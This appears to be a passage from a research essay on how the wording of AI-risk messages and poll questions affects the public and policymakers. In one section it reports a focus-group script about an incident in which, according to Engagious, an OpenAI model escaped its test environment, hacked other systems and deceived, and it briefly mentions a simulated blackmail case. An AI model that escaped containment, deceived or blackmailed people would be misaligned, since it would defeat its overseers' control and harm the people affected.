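Johanna Roniger, in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, tried to vary the emotion of a message while keeping the danger the same. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, she gave 1,200 Americans either one of three articles or none. Every article said that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article described only the risks, the hopeful one highlighted efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. Lightspeed Grants, which funds work on existential risk, paid for the study.

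The fearful article raised risk perception most, and 9 per cent of its readers called the existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of people who had read nothing. It also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article increased this support most, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Its readers were more likely to think that regulation would work, and they found the article more credible. People who felt more afraid supported regulation more.

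The study used one article per emotion, so, as a commenter pointed out, any other difference between the texts could have produced these results. Roniger says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and finds it hard to draw solid recommendations from this study alone. Comparisons based on the emotions people reported are weaker evidence than comparisons based on the articles they read, because she randomly assigned only the articles.

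Other frightening messages have been studied much more extensively. The 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues covered 248 samples with more than 27,000 people, mostly in studies of health. These messages had a small to moderate effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour (d = 0.29), and the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired. This does not fit easily with the idea that people reject extinction warnings because they can't bear to think about death, since warnings about smoking and cancer also bring death to mind and are effective on average.

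Warnings work better when they offer a remedy, and for AI the remedy is usually a law. Roniger's hopeful article may have done well because it gave readers a reason to think a law could work. The FrameWorks Institute advises campaigners to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI differently. Writers can follow this advice without toning down the danger, as long as the warning also explains what the proposed rule would prevent.

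### Vivid details and a real incident

Psychologists have had trouble confirming campaigners' common assumption that vivid details persuade people. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and found little evidence that vivid information affects judgments more than dull information does. In a 1988 study with other colleagues, they found that people expected colourful messages to be more persuasive, but these did not change participants' own attitudes any more than plain ones did. This casts doubt on MaxDiff and other tests that ask people which message is most compelling.

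Later experiments help explain the mixed results. In 1993 Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly found that vivid details made a message less memorable and less persuasive when people were not paying close attention. In 2000 Stephen Smith and David Shaffer found that vivid details helped a message when they illustrated its main point and hurt it when they didn't. The disappointing message about the AI therapist told a vivid story but didn't say what should be done about the problem.

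A real event can be vivid and also give people new evidence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that the American message-testing firm held in July and August 2026. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned a dial to show their reactions as they heard a script. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

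Between the rounds, the full details of an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became public. According to Engagious, an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. The second script described this incident instead of quoting the executives. Most participants had not heard about it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed far-fetched to them. Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable".

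The groups were small, and people were not randomly assigned to one script or the other. Engagious does not give the number of participants or name a client. Between rounds, it also removed the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received, and added an acknowledgement that the risks sounded like science fiction. These changes could have contributed to the better reception, as could a month of news about the incident. The finding is a good reason to run a randomised test of two scripts that differ only in whether they quote the executives or describe the incident.

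It is still plausible, because the incident answers an objection that the executives' warnings do not. In the Rethink Priorities survey, about 9 per cent of those who disagreed with the extinction statement said that AI would stay under human control, often reasoning that it does only what people program it to do. An executive's opinion gives these people little reason to change their minds, and they may suspect that the executive is advertising a powerful product. A model that broke out of its test environment is a counterexample to their view. The warnings that Hou and colleagues tested included a similar case, the simulated blackmail threat.

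Participants in the first round supported six specific measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The measures included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives viewed these measures more favourably than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. For this audience, at least, naming specific rules mattered more than convincing people of the risk of extinction.

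## Poll questions about AI rules and the race with China

Campaigners on both sides of the debate over AI rules quote polls, and their opponents often reply that the wording produced the result. Changing a question's wording has usually moved support for AI rules by a few percentage points, but changing the alternative offered to respondents has moved it by as much as 42 points.

### Three ways to ask about a pause

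In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI systems. The polling firm YouGov soon asked 20,810 American adults about the proposal. The question included a description of the signatories and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69 per cent supported a pause. Because the question included only the reasons for a pause, YouGov ran a second poll that April and randomly gave each of 1,000 people one of three versions.

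Support was 57 per cent when the question asked only about a pause, 61 per cent with the original wording, and 60 per cent when it also quoted critics who said the letter overstated the risks. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But with about 330 people per version, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more.

With the original wording, support for a pause fell from 69 per cent in one poll to 61 per cent in another only days later, a bigger gap than any between the three versions. The first poll took place just after the letter came out, when news coverage was at its height, and the second included only citizens. Question order probably doesn't explain the fall, because people in the second poll had just answered questions about AI ending the human race, which should have raised support for a pause if they had any effect.

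Rethink Priorities (2023) found less support later that month, with 51 per cent of Americans in favour and 25 per cent against. Its researchers suggested that their more neutral question explained the difference. In the question, they wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed, instead of more than 1,000, and that others disagreed. But they also recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, so the sample could explain the gap.

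Polls by different organisations can produce very different results even when the question is almost the same. In January 2023, 55 per cent of people in a Monmouth University poll favoured a federal agency for AI modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question in April and found 70 per cent in favour.

Monmouth and Rethink Priorities also asked whether AI would do more good than harm. In Monmouth's poll, 9 per cent said it would, compared with 48 per cent in Rethink Priorities' poll. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities thought may have made people picture something hostile. Hou and colleagues later found that verbs like "think" had almost no effect, so the phrase probably explains little of the 39-point gap. The two polls also offered different answer options.

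### Eight questions about oversight

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely American voters about AI rules in many different ways. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows that support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight questions. The institute campaigns on AI policy and used opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, so its percentages may not match those of all voters. Comparisons between its questions are safer because the same kind of people answered all of them.

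| Oversight on offer | What respondents weighed it against | For (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78 | 8 |
| Safety tests before release, required by law | Opponents' arguments | 71 | 13 |
| More government review of models | Helping firms develop AI quickly | 69 | 19 |
| Formal review, as for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68 | 20 |
| Required review | Voluntary review | 65 | 22 |
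| Formal review before release | Opponents' arguments | 65 | 19 |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62 | 24 |
| Government testing for security risks | Opponents' arguments | 59 | 23 |

The eight questions that the institute presents as framings of one issue describe different policies. Four concern government review of advanced models before release. One of these compares review to drug approval, another lists dangers such as bioweapons, and a third gives no arguments. Support for the four ranged only from 65 to 69 per cent, and differences this small could be due to chance.

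The highest and lowest figures came from questions about something else. Support reached 78 per cent when the only alternative was no regulation, under which AI developers would have no legal duties and users would bear all the responsibility for illegal activity. Support was lowest for tests run by government experts. That question included critics' argument that the tests could give the government too much influence over private companies. The 71 per cent figure was for a bill under which companies would test their own models. A voter who distrusts the government could consistently support that bill and oppose the government tests. The AI Policy Institute itself says on its website that "the size of the oversight majority depends on the question".

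The biggest majorities came from statements presented without an alternative or opposing argument. For example, 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and this one included no drawbacks. It did not specify who would control the switch or what would happen to hospitals or banks that relied on the system.

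### One ban, two alternatives

The AI Policy Institute also asked about bans, and its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full questions. Two of the questions offered respondents an identically worded option to forbid new data centres in their community. In one question, the alternative was to allow data centres with no AI-specific regulation. In the other, it was to allow them with "guardrails" on the AI systems, such as safety requirements and help for workers who lose their jobs.

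A similar pair of questions was about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's until research showed they would be safe. The table gives the percentage who chose each ban.

| Proposed ban | Alternative: no AI-specific rules | Alternative: guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| New data centres in the community | 57 | 38 |
| AI systems more powerful than today's | 63 | 21 |

These gaps can appear without anyone changing their mind. A voter who likes data centres with guardrails best, a ban second, and data centres without rules least will choose the ban when the alternative is no rules and reject it when the alternative is guardrails. If 19 per cent of voters rank the options this way and everyone else answers the same both times, support for the ban falls from 57 to 38 per cent. The drop comes from the options offered, and it would be just as large if the pollster replaced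 every word in the ban with a synonym.

The poll questions offered different outcomes, unlike the two versions of the disease problem, so the answers are consistent with each other. They would mislead only someone who quoted one of them as the level of support for a ban.

The institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), comes close to doing that when it describes a 19-point fall in "opposition" to the same facility. But 38 per cent still preferred a ban to a data centre with guardrails, and the 57 per cent included people who would have accepted a regulated one all along. The guardrails applied to the AI systems, not the building, so they would not address noise or electricity bills, though some respondents may have assumed they did.

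It is unclear whether the same people answered both questions. According to its report, the institute used split samples for some topics, but the toplines mark none for these questions. If everyone saw both, some may have noticed what had changed and adjusted their answer. But the 19-point gap is too large to be explained entirely this way, and other polls from the same summer show a similar pattern.

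The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of a nationally representative sample opposed a data centre near their home. In July, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked about 2,200 registered voters to choose between halting all new data centres and setting clear rules for them, including community input and protection against higher electricity bills. Twenty-three per cent chose the halt and 57 per cent chose the rules. The 38-point gap between 61 and 23 per cent overstates the effect of adding an alternative, because a national halt is a bigger step than refusing one local project.

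The answer options matter even more to people who want a halt to advanced AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can show that they can control them, but only 21 per cent chose the temporary ban over guardrails. The ban was broader because it covered any system more powerful than today's, and it would have made building one illegal. Campaigners who quote the 82 per cent as support for a ban, and opponents who quote the 21 per cent as proof that voters don't want one, both omit what respondents were asked.

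### Three messages about an arms race

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that such rules would help China win an AI race. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey included an experiment on this subject, described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All 2,000 respondents read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, weapons and propaganda. A quarter read nothing else, and the rest also read one of three messages, which *Appendix B* gives in full.

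The nationalist message argued that the United States should invest much more to stay ahead, and quoted a leaked memo by a senior security official. The war message warned that both countries might deploy military AI they could not control, which could lead to accidents involving nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The "common humanity" message repeated the paragraph about accidents but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning about the dangers and his statement that researchers could create AI "for the good of the world".

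Respondents then rated two statements. One called for more investment in military AI to keep up with China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other called for cooperation with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages. Only the war message significantly affected ratings, and only for the investment statement.

Zhang and Dafoe report that this message decreased agreement by 27 per cent, which is easy to misread as 27 percentage points. In fact the share who agreed fell from 49 to 46 per cent, and the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 per cent. The 27 per cent is the relative fall in the average score, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). According to *Appendix A*, the researchers counted each "don't know" as the overall average. Applying that rule to the published answers gives an average of about 0.61 without a message and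 0.45 with the war message, and

(0.61 − 0.45) / 0.61 ≈ 27 per cent

when the averages are not rounded first. The change is about 0.17 points on a scale four points long. Expressing it as a percentage is misleading, because the result depends on how the researchers numbered the answers. If they had numbered them from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, which is less than 5 per cent.

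The effect is about 0.15 standard deviations, slightly smaller than groups of about 500 can reliably detect, so if it is real, the survey's estimate is probably too large. Testing the three messages against each other on two statements also took six comparisons, which gave roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm.

The result for the common humanity message is another reason for doubt. Its readers saw the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents, yet 50 per cent of them agreed with more military investment and 13 per cent disagreed, almost the same shares as among people who read no message. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war explains the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending reduced the fear. The war message may also have had no effect.

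The experiment can't show how the phrase "arms race" affects opinions, because everyone read it. It does show that many people saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. Among those who saw no message, about half agreed with each statement, and across the whole sample, answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning about an arms race needs to explain that one policy may come at the expense of the other.

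### Leading China, with and without a price

Polls about the race with China differ mainly in whether they mention a trade-off. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, describes a survey of 2,000 people in the spring of 2025. Respondents rated how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). Thirty-seven per cent chose 10, and 72 per cent chose 6 or higher. RAND concluded that the public appears to agree that winning the race should be a top national priority. But respondents did not rank AI against other priorities, so they could choose 10 without giving up anything.

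Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) probably reflects much the same opinion as RAND's survey, though it seems to show much less enthusiasm. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 43 per cent called American leadership extremely or very important and another 34 per cent called it somewhat important. The total is 77 per cent, close to RAND's figure, so the headline depends on which answers the analyst adds together.

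Other pollsters have asked people to choose between stricter AI rules and a lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China. In a 2025 survey by the same firm, most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, and most also preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive. As in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, people supported both goals when a question didn't make them choose between them.

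The size of the majority for safety depends on how a pollster describes the choice. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI "with limited government regulation" or imposing strict regulations "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader". In response, 43 per cent said limited regulation was the bigger risk, 33 per cent said strict regulation was, and 23 per cent were not sure.

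That question included a harm that might follow from strict rules but none from weak ones. The AI Policy Institute did the opposite when it asked voters to choose between AI safety review and helping American companies develop AI quickly. The introduction mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors, but the answer for quick development did not. The answer for safety review listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Safety review won by 69 to 19 per cent, a 50-point lead, compared with a 10-point lead in the Napolitan question. The two surveys used different samples, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of naming a harm. Measuring that effect properly would require randomly assigning people to versions that named the harms on one side, on both or on neither.

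Answers that appeal to national rivalry can also win majority support in the AI Policy Institute's survey. When respondents were asked which goal they prioritised more, 71 per cent chose keeping powerful AI from "America's enemies" and maintaining a strategic advantage, while 17 per cent chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Supporters of export controls could quote that result, and supporters of safety reviews could quote the 69 per cent from the same 1,007 people. The answers don't conflict, since limits on AI developers can serve both safety and strategic advantage.

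Some polls compare support for AI rules with support for leading China without asking people to choose between them. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes one for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants limits on AI. More respondents supported guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. Respondents could agree with both, so the poll doesn't show which one people would give up.

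The questions that do ask for a choice are worded as if strict American rules would help China. Someone who thinks that China would adopt its own rules, or that safety tests would barely slow American firms, can only express that view by answering "not sure". The Chinese public, at least, also wants regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found the strongest support for regulating AI in China, Britain and the United States.

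## Do words move policymakers?

Politicians read polls, but they also hear directly from lobbyists, researchers and campaigners who choose their words carefully. Legislators might be harder to sway than voters because they have staff, a party line and long practice at hearing arguments. Researchers know less about politicians than about voters, because there are few of them and most ignore surveys. But several teams have run randomised experiments on politicians, including one about AI.

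### An email about AI to every state legislator

Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe a field experiment on all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. In late 2021, the two political scientists worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to send each legislator one of six emails, chosen at random. Every email invited the recipient to a webinar on AI that December.

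Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Detroit man whom police identified with facial recognition software. Others gave neutral facts and a fact sheet. The control emails only introduced the think tank and linked to its website. The emails also differed in subject: some covered the economy and rivalry between countries, and others covered social and ethical effects.

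Schiff and Schiff recorded whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by about 30 per cent compared with the control emails, and expert information raised it by about as much. Legislators of both parties showed as much interest in emails about ethics as in emails about the economy.

The 30 per cent is a relative increase, so its practical size depends on how many legislators engage with a basic email. A similar trial on mental health and addiction policy suggests that few do. According to *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, 18.7 per cent of 6,509 state legislators viewed the first email, 3.2 per cent clicked on a link, and 0.3 per cent, or about 20 people, asked for a consultation. If the AI emails started from a similar click rate, a 30 per cent rise would mean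 about one extra legislator in a hundred.

Rates that low would also make it hard to detect a difference between the effects of stories and facts. If about 2,400 legislators received each of the three kinds of email, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 percentage points or more, so it could have missed stories doing a third better or worse than facts. The result is good evidence that stories don't put legislators off, but weaker evidence that the two approaches work equally well.

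Opening an email also doesn't show that a legislator supports a law. In the mental health trial, 22.8 per cent of legislators viewed the version with economic evidence and local data, compared with 14.9 and 18.5 per cent for the other two versions. But the click rates were almost the same for all three versions (3.3, 3.2 and 2.9 per cent), as were the rates of consultation requests. In the AI experiment, a legislator who attended the webinar might have been looking for reasons to oppose regulation, and some of the clicks may have come from staff. Schiff and Schiff did not measure votes or bills.

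Their experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT's release. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes how American AI policymaking went from appearing bipartisan to being partisan. A story about a wrongful arrest might divide legislators by party more now than it did in 2021.

Legislators with more staff and longer sessions also engaged much more, whichever email they received, and so did those in states that had not yet passed any AI laws. A campaigner with a good story will therefore mostly reach legislators who already have help understanding the subject.

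### Politicians and the disease problem

The AI emails differed in content, so they don't show whether politicians react to wording alone. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, tested this by giving the disease problem to members of parliament and citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The table, based on the study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, shows the estimated percentage who chose the gamble over the certain outcome.

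| Country | Politicians, "saved" | Politicians, "die" | Citizens, "saved" | Citizens, "die" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 80 | 36 | 71 |
| Belgium | 41 | 83 | 32 | 74 |
| Canada | 34 | 79 | 37 | 72 |
| Israel | 53 | 69 | 39 | 66 |

The wording shifted politicians' responses by 39 percentage points and citizens' by 35. Only 154 politicians took part, 29 of them Israeli, so the 4-point difference could easily be due to chance and the Israeli results are weak evidence on their own. But the overall shift among politicians is far too large to be due to chance, and it shows that experience in office does not make people immune to this effect.

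Public scrutiny didn't clearly protect the politicians from bias either. In the disease problem, the researchers varied how accountable participants would be for their choice, but this made no reliable difference to the politicians' answers. In a later round, they asked 382 politicians whether to put another $100 million into a disappointing loan programme. Support was 86 per cent in the basic version and 81 per cent when the scenario set the vote a month before an election, with reporters asking about it. That difference could be due to chance.

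In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen later gave a modified disease problem to 440 local politicians in the United States and again found that their answers changed depending on whether the options were worded as gains or losses. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, compared 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that his field had overstated the differences between the two groups.

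A politician's reaction to wording may be partly sensible, since ministers get most of their options from advisers, whose wording can reveal which option they favour. The disease problem also leaves out party positions, which matter a great deal in real votes. When a politician's party has taken a side on an issue, its position is a much stronger cue than the choice of verb.

Politicians in the three countries also stuck more closely than citizens to whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. A proposed safety test for AI models might therefore get more support in parliament if its sponsor describes it as continuing what AI developers already do voluntarily, provided they really do it.

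### One patient against a complaint rate

*The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites* (Cruz, 2025) tested how much weight elected officials give to one person's story compared with statistics. About 300 officials in Chile read about a patient named Jorge at a local hospital. In one version, Jorge's care was very bad, but only about 1 per cent of patients complained. In the other, his care was excellent, but about 20 per cent complained. The officials rated the hospital 4.3 out of 10 in the first version and 6.8 in the second, so one patient's experience outweighed a twentyfold difference in complaints.

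Cruz concludes that politicians ignored the statistics, but they may have had reasons to discount them. The figures came from the hospital, which has an interest in reporting few complaints. An official who doesn't know the usual complaint rate also can't tell whether 20 per cent is high. That rate is close to normal, since surveys of Chile's municipal health services find that about 17 per cent of patients are dissatisfied. An official who knew this should have thought the 1 per cent hospital outstanding. Jorge's story also always came before the number.

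Officials also remembered a story better than a percentage, though they remembered little of either. On a recall scale from 0 to 2, those who read about one man's bad experience with the tax service scored 0.79, and those who read the percentage of users who complained scored 0.59. A personal angle made no significant difference to which of two newspaper headlines officials chose. About 80 per cent preferred the one on drought either way.

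A sample of 1,325 Chilean citizens reacted to the hospital versions much as the officials did. The officials were, if anything, harsher after Jorge's bad experience, averaging 4.3 compared with the citizens' 4.8. But 93 per cent of the officials held local office, and only about one in eight of those contacted took part.

Personal stories may also help a message get noticed. Brennen reports in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (2025) that policymakers engaged more with emails about substance use research when the sender described their own experience with substance use. Someone who lost a job to AI could write a similar email, but AI researchers warning about a future catastrophe have no experience of it to describe.

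*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) finds that American legislators know, learn and reason much as the public does, yet seem to hold accurate beliefs about a bill by the time they vote on it. Its explanation is that legislative institutions and procedures inform them. If so, a misleading word or anecdote should matter less in a final vote than in a survey. It could matter more in deciding which bills reach a vote, since the legislative process can't correct mistaken beliefs about a problem that nobody has taken up.

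### What local officials already thought

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials from American counties, towns and townships before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 per cent of 524 officials in spring 2022 to 74 per cent of 504 a year later. Republican support rose from 43 to 68 per cent and Democratic support from 75 to 84 per cent.

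Hatz and colleagues asked the same questions both times, so wording can't explain the 18-point rise. They caution that they can't separate ChatGPT's effect from everything else that happened that year. Still, that year's events seem to have shifted officials' answers more than wording changes usually shift answers in polls about AI rules. The share of officials who expected AI's effects up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35 to 55 per cent.

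Most officials were already worried about particular harms. Across both surveys, 83 per cent expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050 and 69 per cent expected more misinformation, while 48 per cent expected fewer jobs in their community. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about most harms and benefits but disagreed more about what to do. Making a Republican official more worried about AI may therefore not gain a vote for regulation.

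Support also varied widely by policy. Among officials, 80 per cent supported stricter data privacy rules, 72 per cent supported a requirement that AI systems be safe, robust and fair, and 52 per cent supported audits of AI used in hiring. Only 24 per cent thought a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be beneficial.

Wording may have more influence on how policymakers judge the details. In one survey, 30 per cent of officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52 per cent did not. A councillor who has never compared a "licence" with an "audit" may take the word as a guide to how strict the rule is, as the people who knew little about basketball did with the wording they were given.

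### Dropping "safety" from two institutes

Governments don't choose agency names at random, so the effect of official vocabulary is harder to study, but the order of events gives some evidence. If officials change a policy and then rename the agency that carries it out, the new name can't have caused the change.

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office.

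Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. They were mostly right about the technical work. In July 2025 the institute launched a research fund of about £15 million for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Alignment is the work researchers most often call "AI safety", and it continued under the new name. The institute did stop focusing on bias, but ministers announced that decision together with the name, so there is no reason to think the word caused it.

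The new name may have been meant for listeners abroad. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. By then an American official could infer something about a speaker's politics from the word "safety", an example of information leakage. British ministers gave other reasons for the change, and nobody has shown that it improved relations with Washington.

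In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would be the industry's main contact in government, test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, assess foreign AI systems, and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

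In the United States, more of the institute's work changed than in Britain, but the changes began before it was renamed. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. That March, *Wired* reported that the institute's parent agency had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to outside researchers and told the researchers to reduce "ideological bias". The institute was renamed three months later. Other work continued, including testing models for national security risks, which the institute had already been doing under Biden through voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

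In both cases, the evidence is consistent with the government changing its priorities first and then choosing a name to match. The new names may still have had effects later. A researcher deciding where to work, or a member of Congress deciding what to fund, may respond differently to "safety" than to "standards and innovation". The American institute might not have survived under its old name. These are reasonable guesses, but testing them would require knowing what would have happened to each institute if it had kept its name.

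### "Race" and "China" in Washington

American officials of both parties describe AI as a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea to 2017, when the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The article quotes Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, on what she calls an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

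Companies have acted as if words do move policymakers. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting work on facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and cited the rivalry in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules for training data.

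Some of these campaigns succeeded, but that doesn't show that their wording was the reason. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, for example, but his stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes. Palantir and Scale AI won large military contracts while warning about China, but the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI and might have signed them anyway.

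Other measures failed even though their supporters used the word. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision meant to halt state AI laws for years, although its supporters had argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China win. That December, Congress's annual defence bill omitted a proposal to make chip companies serve American customers before Chinese ones. Sacks's remark was probably a wry exaggeration, and people tend to remember the times a phrase worked.

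The same language has also accompanied opposite policies. The Biden administration spoke of beating China when it restricted exports of advanced chips, and later when it issued the AI diffusion rule. The Trump administration used the race to justify removing rules on American developers. On chip exports, some of its advisers argued that America wins when the world, including China, runs on American hardware. Because both sides used this language, it can't explain which side won. At most it may have narrowed the debate by making it hard to defend a proposal that had no answer to the question about China. Mutimer made the same claim about "proliferation", and it is just as hard to test here.

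The 2021 email experiment is the closest thing to a randomised test of whether mentioning China sways policymakers. One of its stories was about growing competition between the United States and China, but the economic and geopolitical emails attracted no more interest than the ethical ones. If mentioning China worked as well as Sacks suggests, they should have attracted more. However, the emails went to state legislators, who don't make foreign policy, and the China story was only part of what the researchers compared. Zhang and Dafoe's public experiment doesn't help, because everyone in it read about an arms race.

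Calling the competition a "race" also implies that both countries are pursuing the same goal. Transformer disputes this, reporting that China's main AI plan does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The article comes from a project whose author was writing a paper critical of the race story. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported some of the organisations that shaped Biden's export controls, so its criticism doesn't simply serve its funder's side.

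This language also reaches people outside Washington. When the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai. The plan's first line was about a race for "global dominance", and a Chinese participant at the conference said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence, but it describes a harm that a survey of Americans would miss. The language did not rule out cooperation altogether, since Axios reported in September 2026 that the U.S. and Chinese governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

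## When accurate but vivid wording becomes manipulation

The same experiments that show how words affect people can help speakers choose words that will sway voters and officials. Whether that is fair depends on more than accuracy, since true statements can mislead people, but frightening people does not always involve misleading them. Philosophers call influence "manipulation" when it bypasses or misuses a person's judgment instead of informing it, but they disagree about exactly what that covers.

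### What counts as manipulation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) that an attempt to influence choices is manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Subliminal advertising, if it worked, would be the clearest case, because viewers can't think about a message they never notice. Without the word "sufficiently", the definition would also cover a friend who recommends something in a cheerful voice. But the definition may still miss some cases. Attraction to a food or a person is properly immediate rather than reasoned, so a friend who uses ugly pictures to spoil someone's attraction may be manipulating them without bypassing any deliberation. The philosopher Anne Barnhill raised this problem with Sunstein and discussed it in a published commentary (Barnhill, 2016).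 In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, a summary of his 2025 book, Sunstein now describes manipulation as trickery that prevents people from deliberating.

Robert Noggle instead focuses on the state a manipulator tries to put the target in. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), covers this account and its rivals. On his account, beliefs ought to be true, attention ought to go to what matters for the choice, and fear ought to fit the danger. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he fills Othello with false suspicions. One counterexample is a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, since the parent may give in just to get some peace, without any false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle replied in 2025 that the parent still makes a mistake by acting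 against their own better judgment.

People who accept this kind of account disagree about whether the target's belief must be false in fact or only in the manipulator's opinion. Someone who sincerely but mistakenly warns that superintelligence will kill everyone is a manipulator only if the standard is whether the belief is in fact false.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Framing effects fit this definition well, since people who chose the sure option in the disease problem presumably didn't know that the word "saved" had swayed them. Guilt trips are a poor fit, because the target usually knows what the other person wants. Defenders of the definition can reply that an open guilt trip isn't manipulation, but most people would say it is.

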